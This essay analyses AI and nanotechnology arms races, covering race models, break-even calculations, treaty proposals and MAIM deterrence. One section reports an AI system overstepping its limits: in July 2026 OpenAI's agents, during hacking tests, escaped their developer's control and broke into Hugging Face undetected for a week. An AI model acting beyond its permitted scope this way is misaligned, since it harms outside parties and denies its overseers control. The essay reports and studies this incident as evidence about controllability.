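The claim that a race makes developers careless has a well-known mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *x*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
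- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *x* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival builds a working AI gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between them. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

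Suppose two teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, and neither knows even its own capability. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *es*, so it gains *εes*/*μ*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. It stops reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). If *μ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster.

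If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). Stronger teams choose more safety, so the danger comes mainly from races in which both teams are weak. With *μ* and *e* at 1, the stronger team's capability averages two-thirds and its safety one-third, so the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. The leader sets its safety at the gap divided by *e*, which is just low enough that trying to catch up isn't worth the risk for the other team. The average gap is one-third, so the chance of disaster is again 67 per cent.

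Here are the chances of disaster that their formulas give in a few cases:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = ½, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% | 83% |

Less hostility between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win it.

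We can also use the model to work out what happens if one of two teams withdraws, which Armstrong and colleagues don't do. The remaining team has nobody to beat and can take every precaution, so the team that withdrew gets 1 − *e* for certain. At *e* = 1 that is 0. Racing is worth about 0.17 on average if each team knows only its own capability, so withdrawing is a mistake even though two races in three end in disaster. At *e* = ½, however, withdrawing is worth 0.5 and racing only about 0.33. Even if a team dislikes its rival, it should withdraw without waiting for an agreement if it would much rather see the rival succeed than see a disaster.

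This is the best theoretical case for holding back alone, but it assumes that the remaining team will use its freedom to improve safety. A real rival might be careless by temperament or still have a third competitor to worry about.

### Luck, information and desperate laggards

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

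Luck also changes how information affects safety. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close drop their precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in very decisive races, but safer in less decisive ones.

Their historical examples suggest why a state that holds back should make sure its rival knows. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to pay attention to nuclear weapons, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing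 for the bomb." In both cases one side raced against a rival that was doing much less than it feared. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, so if a state paused but kept its laboratories ready, its rival might give it little credit for pausing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer thinner evidence on safety. They note that in 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the American government was spending heavily. This history shows that governments hurry when success looks close, but publishing results is not the same as taking precautions. The better example is Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations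 made that look improbable, but some of them were still worried when they went ahead with the test in 1945.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race that continues over time, so a state can wait until it understands the technology better. They find that a laggard gambles only if it is very hostile and close enough to win by cutting corners. If the leader pauses, a rival that was far behind could therefore get just close enough to gamble, although the risk would fall again if it caught up completely. In the same model, making a technology somewhat safer can also backfire, because states may then deploy versions they would previously have considered too dangerous. A leader could try to offer the laggard a better option than gambling. In *The IAEA Solution*, which uses a similar model, the laggard agrees to stay away from one technology in exchange for the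 leader's discoveries in others.

### When would holding back alone pay?

A worked example shows how these considerations combine. The numbers are invented. Suppose that winning is worth 50 to a state, losing is worth −50, and a disaster shared by everyone is worth −500. If the state races, there is a 20 per cent risk of disaster and, failing that, a 60 per cent chance of winning:

0.2 × (−500) + 0.8 × (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−50)) = −92

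If the state holds back, it still has a 10 per cent chance of winning when there is no disaster, perhaps because the rival's project stalls. With no disaster, holding back is worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−50) = −40. If the risk of disaster falls to 10 per cent, the expected value is −86, which is better than racing. If it falls only to 15 per cent, the expected value is −109, which is worse. The two options break even at a risk of about 11.3 per cent, so the state's restraint has to remove nearly half of the danger.

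The break-even point moves a long way when the stakes change:

| Disaster | Losing | Value of racing | Holding back is better if the risk falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | −50 | −92 | 11.3% |
| −5,000 | −50 | −992 | 19.2% |
| −500 | −500 | −236 | never better |

If disaster is ten times worse than losing the race, cutting the risk of disaster by less than one percentage point is enough to justify holding back. But if the two are equally bad, holding back is never justified, even if it removes the risk altogether. Someone who expects human extinction and someone who expects conquest can therefore agree on every probability and still give opposite advice.

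How much one side's restraint reduces the risk depends partly on where the risk comes from. If it comes equally and independently from the two projects, each contributes about 10.6 per cent, and removing one is just enough to make holding back worthwhile in the original example. If only the winner's project can cause a disaster, one state's withdrawal helps only if the rival becomes more careful. If the rival was already the more reckless, withdrawal could increase the risk.

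Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a state should pause even though its rival keeps racing. In their model a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a disaster −*C*. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and one that pauses and wins has none. The state should pause alone if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1

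where *s* is 0.85, *L* is the state's chance of losing if both sides behaved alike, and *B* is 0.15 divided by *σ*, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is.

When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and the outcome is fairly predictable (*σ* = 0.1), two evenly matched states should each pause alone if disaster would be at least about nine times as bad as victory would be good. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning should pause if disaster is at least as bad as victory is good, but a laggard with a 10 per cent chance should pause only if the ratio is at least about 17. Uncertainty favours restraint, and doubling *σ* lowers the threshold for evenly matched states from about nine to about two. Since many people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as supremacy is good, these results look like strong support for pausing alone.

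But a "pause" in Roussel and colleagues' model amounts to careful development, because a state that pauses can still win. An evenly matched state that pauses alone wins 18 per cent of the time, and the strong leader still wins 67 per cent. If a state that paused could not win, racing would always be better in the model, however terrible the disaster, because the rival would win for certain and run the same 15 per cent risk. The state that stopped would give up its chance of victory without making anybody safer. Their result therefore supports a leader slowing down to take precautions, much as Drexler wanted, but not dropping out of the race.

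There are other reasons to treat the paper with caution. Its 15 per cent figure is based on surveys of experts, who disagree widely. Its evidence that governments are becoming more worried consists largely of declarations and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, before an American president called such warnings a hoax. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

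### What happened at Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence about how well developers control their existing systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

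The incident shows that a leading developer could fail to contain its own systems and take a week to find out. That is worrying for a race between states, because a government could seriously harm a rival before it knew it had done anything. If the target had been a foreign military network, its owners might reasonably have assumed the attack was deliberate.

The incident does not show that superintelligence would be impossible to control. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew, and later paused some of its training. We also cannot infer from a single incident whether the risk of disaster is 15 or 20 per cent, or how much of it is due to competition.

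The incident also weakens the claim that a state gives up no usable weapon by holding back. The agents broke into another company even though they were out of their developer's control. A reckless government might be willing to use such systems against an enemy even if it could not fully control them. AI that endangers its owner can therefore be useful as a weapon well before it is dangerous enough to destroy everyone, and a state that gave it up alone would lose that weapon. This is a good reason to limit any halt to the most powerful systems. Katzke and Futerman's halt would cover only projects to build frontier general-purpose AI, leaving military drones and automated hacking tools to separate agreements.

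## The argument for negotiated limits, and the treaties proposed

A state can race, stop on its own, or offer to hold back if its rivals do the same and check that they comply. People who favour such agreements say this third option means that states don't have to choose between racing and disarming. A state that keeps its laboratories, staff and right to resume work has not disarmed, because it can go back to racing if a rival cheats.

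An agreement to hold back works only if a state can discover cheating early enough to start racing again on equal terms. Let *d* be the chance that it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, shared restraint is worth 3, a shared race 2, and racing against a rival that holds back 4. Cheating on an agreement is then worth 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which is less than 3 when *d* is more than one half. An agreement that makes timely discovery more likely than not therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

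It also reduces the trust that each side needs. In the stag hunt where holding back alone means conquest, at −10, a state had to be 92 per cent sure of its rival. If timely discovery again leads to a shared race, holding back is better whenever

*p*/(1 − *p*) > 12(1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*)

where *p* is the chance that the rival keeps its word. With an even chance of timely discovery, the state needs to be 80 per cent sure of its rival. With a 90 per cent chance, it needs to be only 39 per cent sure, so it can sign an agreement with a government that it expects to cheat. The hard part is to find a limit whose violation other states can see, and can see soon enough.

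### Why equals would threaten each other

The physicist Mark Gubrud made an early case for limits on assemblers in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. He argued that the cost of developing assemblers rises steeply the sooner a country tries to have them, so a crash programme might put it only a few years ahead, and countries that could not afford one would not be far behind. He expected several powers to have assemblers at about the same time and thought this would be more dangerous than the nuclear stand-off.

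He borrowed two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if pulling ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first brings one. Assemblers would make both arms races and crises unstable.

An advanced assembler might copy itself in 15 minutes. A state that began to build up an hour before its rival would be four doublings ahead, with 16 times as many machines. Gubrud thought even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful first strike. The build-up would slow only when materials or energy ran short, perhaps within a day. The rival would then catch up, so the leader might have its advantage for only an hour or so and would have a strong reason to use it at once.

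If both sides survived the build-up, their weapons would be mixed in the oceans and in orbit. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, and adding machines would bring each one closer to its nearest enemy and shorten the warning. Swarms of tiny sensors would also find missile submarines, which have helped keep nuclear deterrence stable because they can survive a first strike.

An arms race does not require hatred. In the Foresight Institute's scenario of a Japanese lead, the great powers are allies and none seems particularly hostile. But they keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, and their military planners have to consider what the others could do as well as what they intend. As the planners look further, they find more ways for the leading power to strike first.

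Gubrud thought that advanced AI could create the same danger without assemblers. People limited the pace of the Cold War because they got tired, made mistakes and resisted being sent to war. Automated factories and armies would remove those limits. A fully automated factory could in principle build another factory, but much more slowly than an assembler could. A state can copy AI software in minutes, but its stock of chips limits how many copies it can run, and a chip factory takes years to build. Gubrud's race of a few hours therefore depends on assemblers, which nobody has made, and a race between today's AI powers would leave more time for diplomacy.

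He conceded that a ban on using assemblers to make weapons is easy to dismiss as impossible to check. But he thought the greatest threat was the sheer quantity of weapons, and that a promise not to mass-produce them, or to prepare factories to do so, would be easier to check. Each state would let its treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on its territory. His most urgent proposal in 1997 was a worldwide ban on weapons in orbit and on ground-based weapons aimed at satellites. He also wanted governments to settle who owns the resources of the oceans and space before new machines made them worth fighting over. In the long run he saw no way to avoid war except an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime", under which countries would keep their own local laws.

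The speed that makes Gubrud's arms race dangerous would also make his treaty fragile. A country whose factories could produce an arsenal in a day could break out of the treaty in a day, so monthly inspections would be useless. A treaty would therefore have to limit the factories as well as the weapons. Gubrud expected countries to withdraw from a weak agreement in a serious crisis, so he wanted a treaty in place while they were at peace. But the only natural supporters of arms control are people who fear war, and there are few of them in peacetime.

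### Regulation or abolition

In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002), Sean Howard, editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, proposed an "Inner Space" treaty for the world of atoms and molecules. He drafted two versions because he thought negotiators would have to choose between regulating nanotechnology and abolishing it.

The milder version adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 almost clause by clause. It would let all states use nanotechnology for peaceful purposes but ban them from developing, testing or deploying nanotechnological weapons. Governments would license and supervise their own companies, pay for any damage they did to other countries, and tell the United Nations what work was under way and where. Each state could inspect the others' facilities after giving reasonable notice, but no agency would enforce the treaty.

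The model fits badly, as Howard partly acknowledged. Few countries can reach the Moon, and everyone can see them launch. Nanotechnology laboratories are much more numerous and look like any other advanced chemistry or biology laboratory, and reasonable notice of an inspection would give a violator time to hide evidence. It is also hard to tell peaceful or defensive work from preparations for attack. Howard's example was a $50 million contract for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop army uniforms that would stop bullets and biological weapons. A rival might think it dangerous to assume that soldiers so well protected would be used only for defence.

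The stricter version would forbid all engineering at this scale. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would monitor the ban, carry out challenge inspections (which a state must accept when others suspect it of cheating) and refer offenders to the UN Security Council. The Foresight Institute, in a notice with the same title as Howard's article, objected that such a ban would stop nearly all scientific and technological progress. This is only a slight exaggeration, because the definition of nanotechnology Howard used covers work to tolerances below 100 nanometres. Chipmakers now work well below that, so the treaty would outlaw new computers along with assemblers.

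The Security Council is also a weak last resort. The United States, Russia and China can each veto its decisions, and they are among the countries most likely to race. So the organisation could punish a small state, but probably none of the states Drexler or Gubrud had in mind.

### Limits an inspector can see

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, tried to avoid these problems by choosing narrower targets. His approach is preventive arms control, which means limiting a weapon before armies have it. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, a companion to his 2006 book on military nanotechnology, concentrated on weapons that could arrive without assemblers, most of them ten or more years away. He recommended:

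- a ban on mobile robots smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, for civilians as well as armies, with exceptions for jobs such as surgery, pipe inspection and searching collapsed buildings;
- a ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres, with possible exceptions for important civilian uses;
- a ban on guns and ammunition that contain no metal, because detectors would miss them;
- a ban on armed vehicles and aircraft without crews, or, failing that, a rule that a person must decide when they fire;
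- a ten-year moratorium on body implants that have no medical purpose;
- a ban on all space weapons, and an agreed reading of the chemical and biological weapons treaties that covers microscopic machines.

An inspector can usually check the size limit on robots with a ruler, without understanding what is inside. Altmann set the limit below the size of the crewless weapons that armies already had, so nobody would have to scrap anything. He admitted that inspectors could not check the rule about human decisions in the same way, because an army could change the software after they left. As with most of the laws of war, others could only judge a government's compliance afterwards.

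A review of Altmann's book in the American Physical Society's Forum on Physics & Society praised him for proposing limits that did not interfere with useful products that already existed. Many of those limits would interfere a great deal now. Photographers, farmers and both armies in Ukraine fly drones smaller than half a metre. A ban that would have taken away almost nothing in 2005 would now take away one of the main weapons of the war there. This supports Altmann's case for acting early and also shows how quickly the chance to do so can pass.

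Altmann also saw a use for unilateral restraint. The United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology research as the rest of the world combined, so he thought it was probably in "a virtual arms race with itself". If it held back from the most dangerous uses, no rival would threaten it with them for a considerable time, and it could use that time to negotiate binding treaties. His argument is compatible with Drexler's warning, but restraint would be much riskier for a country whose rival was only a few months behind.

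### Rules without an enforcer

Drexler, Merkle and others drew up guidelines for developers at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, which the Foresight Institute organised with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. According to Freitas and Merkle, who both worked on the final text, the central rule is that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could make the replicator depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast by its operators. The designer could also prevent the replicator from evolving by encrypting its blueprint so that any copying error would turn the blueprint into nonsense.

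The guidelines are voluntary. They recommend that people who refuse to follow them have less access to patents, technology and markets, and suggest that insurers could offer discounts to those who comply. In June 2000 Zyvex, which employed both Freitas and Merkle, became the first company to support them. Its president wanted even military funding agencies to require a pledge to follow them. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that drew on the guidelines and called for a study of safety rules for self-replicating machines. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

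Such rules might prevent accidents but would do little to stop an arms race. A government that wanted a weapon that could spread by itself would not sign. The guidelines also say that international controls should not restrict "defensive measures by responsible members of the international community", and every government believes it is responsible. The guidelines would be more useful inside a treaty, as a technical standard for inspectors to apply.

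The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted an institution as well as rules. In the Center's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), its director, Mike Treder, said of the institution, "We don't need it today", but added that the technology might arrive before the institution was ready. His colleague Chris Phoenix had little doubt that the technology would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). No one had built an assembler by 2013, and the three decades end in 2033.

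Treder (2005) argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that an administration was necessary because assemblers would weaken the two things that had kept the great powers at peace, fear of nuclear retaliation and dependence on trade. A country that could make everything it needed from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers. It could also turn a tested design into a vast arsenal overnight, so its neighbours would never know how strong it was. Treder rejected relinquishment as impractical, and also rejected waiting to see what happened. He did not settle who would run the administration or what it could do to a government that ignored it, and he called for thirty further studies.

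Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, wanted a wider system covering genetic and information technologies too. One body could then handle a danger that spans two fields, such as an AI system that designs assemblers, but it would need the consent of many more industries.

### Building it together

Rivals could also agree to develop a technology jointly. Drexler considered this for the United States and the Soviet bloc and thought it need not be harder than arms control. The comparison is fair, since in both cases each side has to make sure the other has no secret laboratory. Joint work would help with this, because scientists who share a laboratory learn how much their colleagues know. Each government would then have a better idea of how far the other could get on its own. But a government could also use what its scientists learned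 to start a secret project at home.

One similar proposal for AI is a joint international project in which governments would pool their money, chips and researchers to build the most advanced systems. Another is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023. It would leave the work to countries and companies and send inspectors. The IAEA checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It has no forces of its own and reports violations to the Security Council, so an AI agency built the same way would face the same vetoes as Howard's organisation. The exchange of discoveries in *The IAEA Solution* would at least give the weaker side a reason to join.

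In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang called for a different kind of international body, a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government offered to host it in Shanghai. The proposal was mainly about common rules and wider access to AI, and it did not limit how capable a system could become. The organization would not stop a race to superintelligence, but it could give governments a place to negotiate about the race.

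### A halt on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, form its first executive council, and try to bring in every other country.

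Scher and colleagues insist on an agreement because they think one country's restraint would gain very little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Their main limit applies to compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system:

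- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nobody could train a system.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would need approval and the coalition would monitor the work.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, anyone could go ahead.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing to train as the treaty would allow. People could still use existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

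If each chip performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, sixteen chips would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade monitoring but could hardly break the ban.

That changes if researchers keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Four years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of 81, so the hidden cluster could do in 18 days what used to take four years. They would therefore also restrict research on more capable general AI, but exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people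 have the skills for this research.

Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or an air strike. The halt could last for decades. It might end once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and a joint project was in place under worldwide monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore leave joint development until the end of a halt. They do not think it can replace one, because nobody, whether at a company or an international body, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

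They acknowledge that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some benefits of better AI, and inspections could expose secrets. They also say that there is no political will for the treaty, and suggest starting with information exchanges and other confidence-building measures. Breakout time is another weakness, because the treaty leaves most chips in use and a country that abandoned it could move quickly. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more, but the world would also lose the safe uses of AI.

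The treaty may also come too late in its present form. Scher and colleagues point out that limits on training are enough only while no existing system could cause a catastrophe just by running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no catastrophe, but the break-in suggests that a treaty signed now should also limit how companies run their strongest systems.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would join | Who would enforce it |
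|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud's security system | Mass production of weapons by assemblers; space weapons | All states, the leading powers above all | Treaty partners at first, later a global security system |
| "Inner Space" treaty, milder version | Nanotechnological weapons | All states | Each state, through mutual inspection |
| "Inner Space" treaty, stricter version | All engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules | All states | A new organisation and the Security Council |
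| Preventive arms control | Very small robots and sensors, crewless weapons, metal-free guns and others | All states, ideally with the United States | Inspectors, and in the long run international courts and forces |
| Global administration of molecular manufacturing | Not settled | All states | A new international body |
| Monterey guidelines | Replicators that can copy themselves in nature | Developers who volunteer | Nobody, apart from commercial pressure |
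| Joint development | Secret national projects | The rival powers | The partners themselves |
| AI agency modelled on the IAEA | Projects that break agreed safety rules | States with advanced AI | Inspectors who report to a higher body |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No level of capability | Any state | Not settled |
| MIRI halt on superintelligence | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then everyone | The coalition, with sanctions and, if necessary, disruption |

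### Where to draw the line

One objection to all these plans is that research is gradual. The Ottawa researchers went from placing one pair of carbon atoms to building a chain of four, and it won't be clear which later experiment turns chemistry into an assembler. AI companies likewise release a series of models, each somewhat better than the last. If a treaty forbids only the finished weapon, a country can legally do nearly all the work and then finish it in secret. A treaty that forbids work early enough to prevent this will also forbid a great deal of harmless science, as Howard's stricter version does.

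Defenders can reply that the line has to be visible to both sides and well short of the danger, but need not match a boundary in nature. That is why Altmann measured robots and Scher and colleagues count operations. But a fixed line may not stay short of the danger. If computing needs fall by a factor of three each year, then after five years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what needed about 240 times as many when the treaty began. The council could lower the limit, but each reduction would need a fresh negotiation and would bring more ordinary computers under inspection.

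Gradual progress also limits what a country can gain by cheating, a point critics tend to overlook. If a system trained with twice the permitted computing is only slightly better, the cheater gains little and other countries have time to respond. Cheating brings a large advantage when progress comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. A similar discovery in a secret laboratory could undo the treaty before anyone noticed.

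Self-replication would be the biggest jump in what assemblers can do, so it seems the natural place to set a limit, but that limit may be easy to break. A nanofactory that makes only medicines and one that also makes parts for more nanofactories could be the same machine with different instructions. An inspector would then have to check the software, which Altmann thought impractical for armed robots, or confirm that the hardware physically could not make its own parts.

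### States that stay out

A treaty does not bind countries that refuse to sign it. Treder thought it almost impossible to stop molecular manufacturing everywhere, because China, Europe and Japan all had thriving nanotechnology programmes in 2005.

How much countries outside an agreement matter depends on what its members fear. If they fear conquest, they only have to stay ahead of those countries, and an agreement between the leading powers could be enough for as long as their lead lasts. But if they fear a superintelligence that nobody can control, a single outsider could bring about the disaster by building one. Scher and colleagues have this second fear, so they need every country to take part.

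Scher and colleagues would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to those that stayed out of the agreement. They expect nearly every country to give in to joint pressure from the United States and China. That is plausible for a few years. But if the next competitor could catch up in two years and the halt lasts for thirty, the coalition would have to hold off every outsider for decades, while chips get cheaper and more widely available. A five-year pause would be much easier to defend. Scher and colleagues think it might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

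Altmann suggested that other countries could adopt a treaty even if the United States refused, as they did with the 1997 treaty against landmines. This precedent is weaker for AI than for some of the small weapons he studied, because a country that bans landmines spares its own people whatever other countries do, but a superintelligence treaty without the leading developers would bind only the countries that were already behind.

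An agreement could make restraint conditional on what outsiders do too, by letting members resume work if any country passed a stated limit. Members would then not be disarming, even if the treaty failed. But the same clause would give each member a legal excuse to leave, and a government that wanted to race could find a threatening outsider whenever it liked. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between the risk of a secret foreign project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

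### An enforcer with too much power

An agency that could stop a great power from building a decisive weapon would have to be very powerful. Gubrud worried that a world government could become a global tyranny, and hoped that countries would adopt common laws by agreement, but he did not explain who would command the forces behind those laws. Altmann went further and proposed moving step by step towards an international monopoly of legitimate force, with criminal courts to punish offenders. He doubted that national armies could go on guaranteeing security, because inspections thorough enough to find tiny weapons would also expose the secrets that armies depend on. His reasoning is consistent, but governments that won't admit inspectors are unlikely to give up their armies.

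Scher and colleagues answer that the world is already heading towards something worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is slightly at odds with their belief that nobody will be able to control it, but either outcome would be terrible. A halt also has an advantage over a joint project, because the enforcer never possesses the technology. Anyone who seized a joint project, whether its staff or its host country, could gain the overwhelming power Drexler expected the leading force to have.

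The enforcer could still track chips, watch researchers and approve experiments. Scher and colleagues would limit the abuse of these powers through narrow legal authority, openness and control by several countries. The United States and China could also check each other on the council, since each would do its own monitoring. That would protect those two countries better than others, because they could use the treaty to keep every other country permanently behind. Other governments would have good reason to demand seats on the council before handing over their chips. But Scher and colleagues want a small council that can act quickly, which it would have to do to keep lowering its limits as methods improved.

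## The argument for deterrence and shared defences

A treaty on superintelligence needs an enforcer, but a state may trust neither the enforcer nor its rivals. Such a state could instead keep the means to wreck a rival's project and make sure the rival knows it. Or it could build defences good enough that losing the race would not leave it at anyone's mercy. If either plan worked, the state could slow down without disarming, even if it had no lead and no treaty.

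### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of the first plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence. A rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would have reason to disable the project in either case, and a government that expects this has less reason to start.

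A bid for dominance would provoke an attack, but selling chatbots or training a slightly better model would not. The clearest example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. Recursion matters because it could turn a short lead into a long one. If research became ten times as fast, a rival three months behind would lack progress that used to take two and a half years.

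The attacks could escalate through these steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Hackers or recruited insiders secretly spoil the training, so that the finished system disappoints its makers.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or the power station that supplies it.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, which could lead to general war.

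Hendrycks and colleagues think the missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think MAIM is already the default, because states can do all of this now. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable factories. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a government wants for the race.

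But the ability to sabotage a project deters a rival only if the rival expects the sabotage and changes its plans, and there is little sign of this. Four months after the proposal appeared, the White House announced a race for global dominance in AI and did not treat foreign sabotage as a reason to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that Hendrycks and colleagues don't clearly distinguish whether states *will* behave this way from whether they *should*.

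The proposal is more convincing as advice. Governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, agree on limited responses, and put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few civilians. They would avoid fortifying their projects and eventually admit inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a route to treaties, since a wary state will not accept a halt unless it can detect and stop violations. The penalties in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted also escalate to disruption, so the two plans differ mainly in whether the threat or the agreement comes first.

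### The nuclear comparison

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering an attack. Submarines that an enemy cannot find are the best-known source of this "second-strike capability". A government that has it can wait without losing the power to retaliate.

Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes, since a completed superintelligence might be able to block any attack. Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, therefore argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He points out that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to keep that ability.

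| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| Visibility | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not |
| Time to respond | Minutes | Months or years, according to Hendrycks and Khoja; perhaps days or weeks, according to critics |
| Threshold | Clear | Research becomes automatic by degrees |
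| Second strike | Submarines and other hidden weapons survive | Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes |
| Cost of the response to its target | The destruction of the country | The loss or delay of a project |

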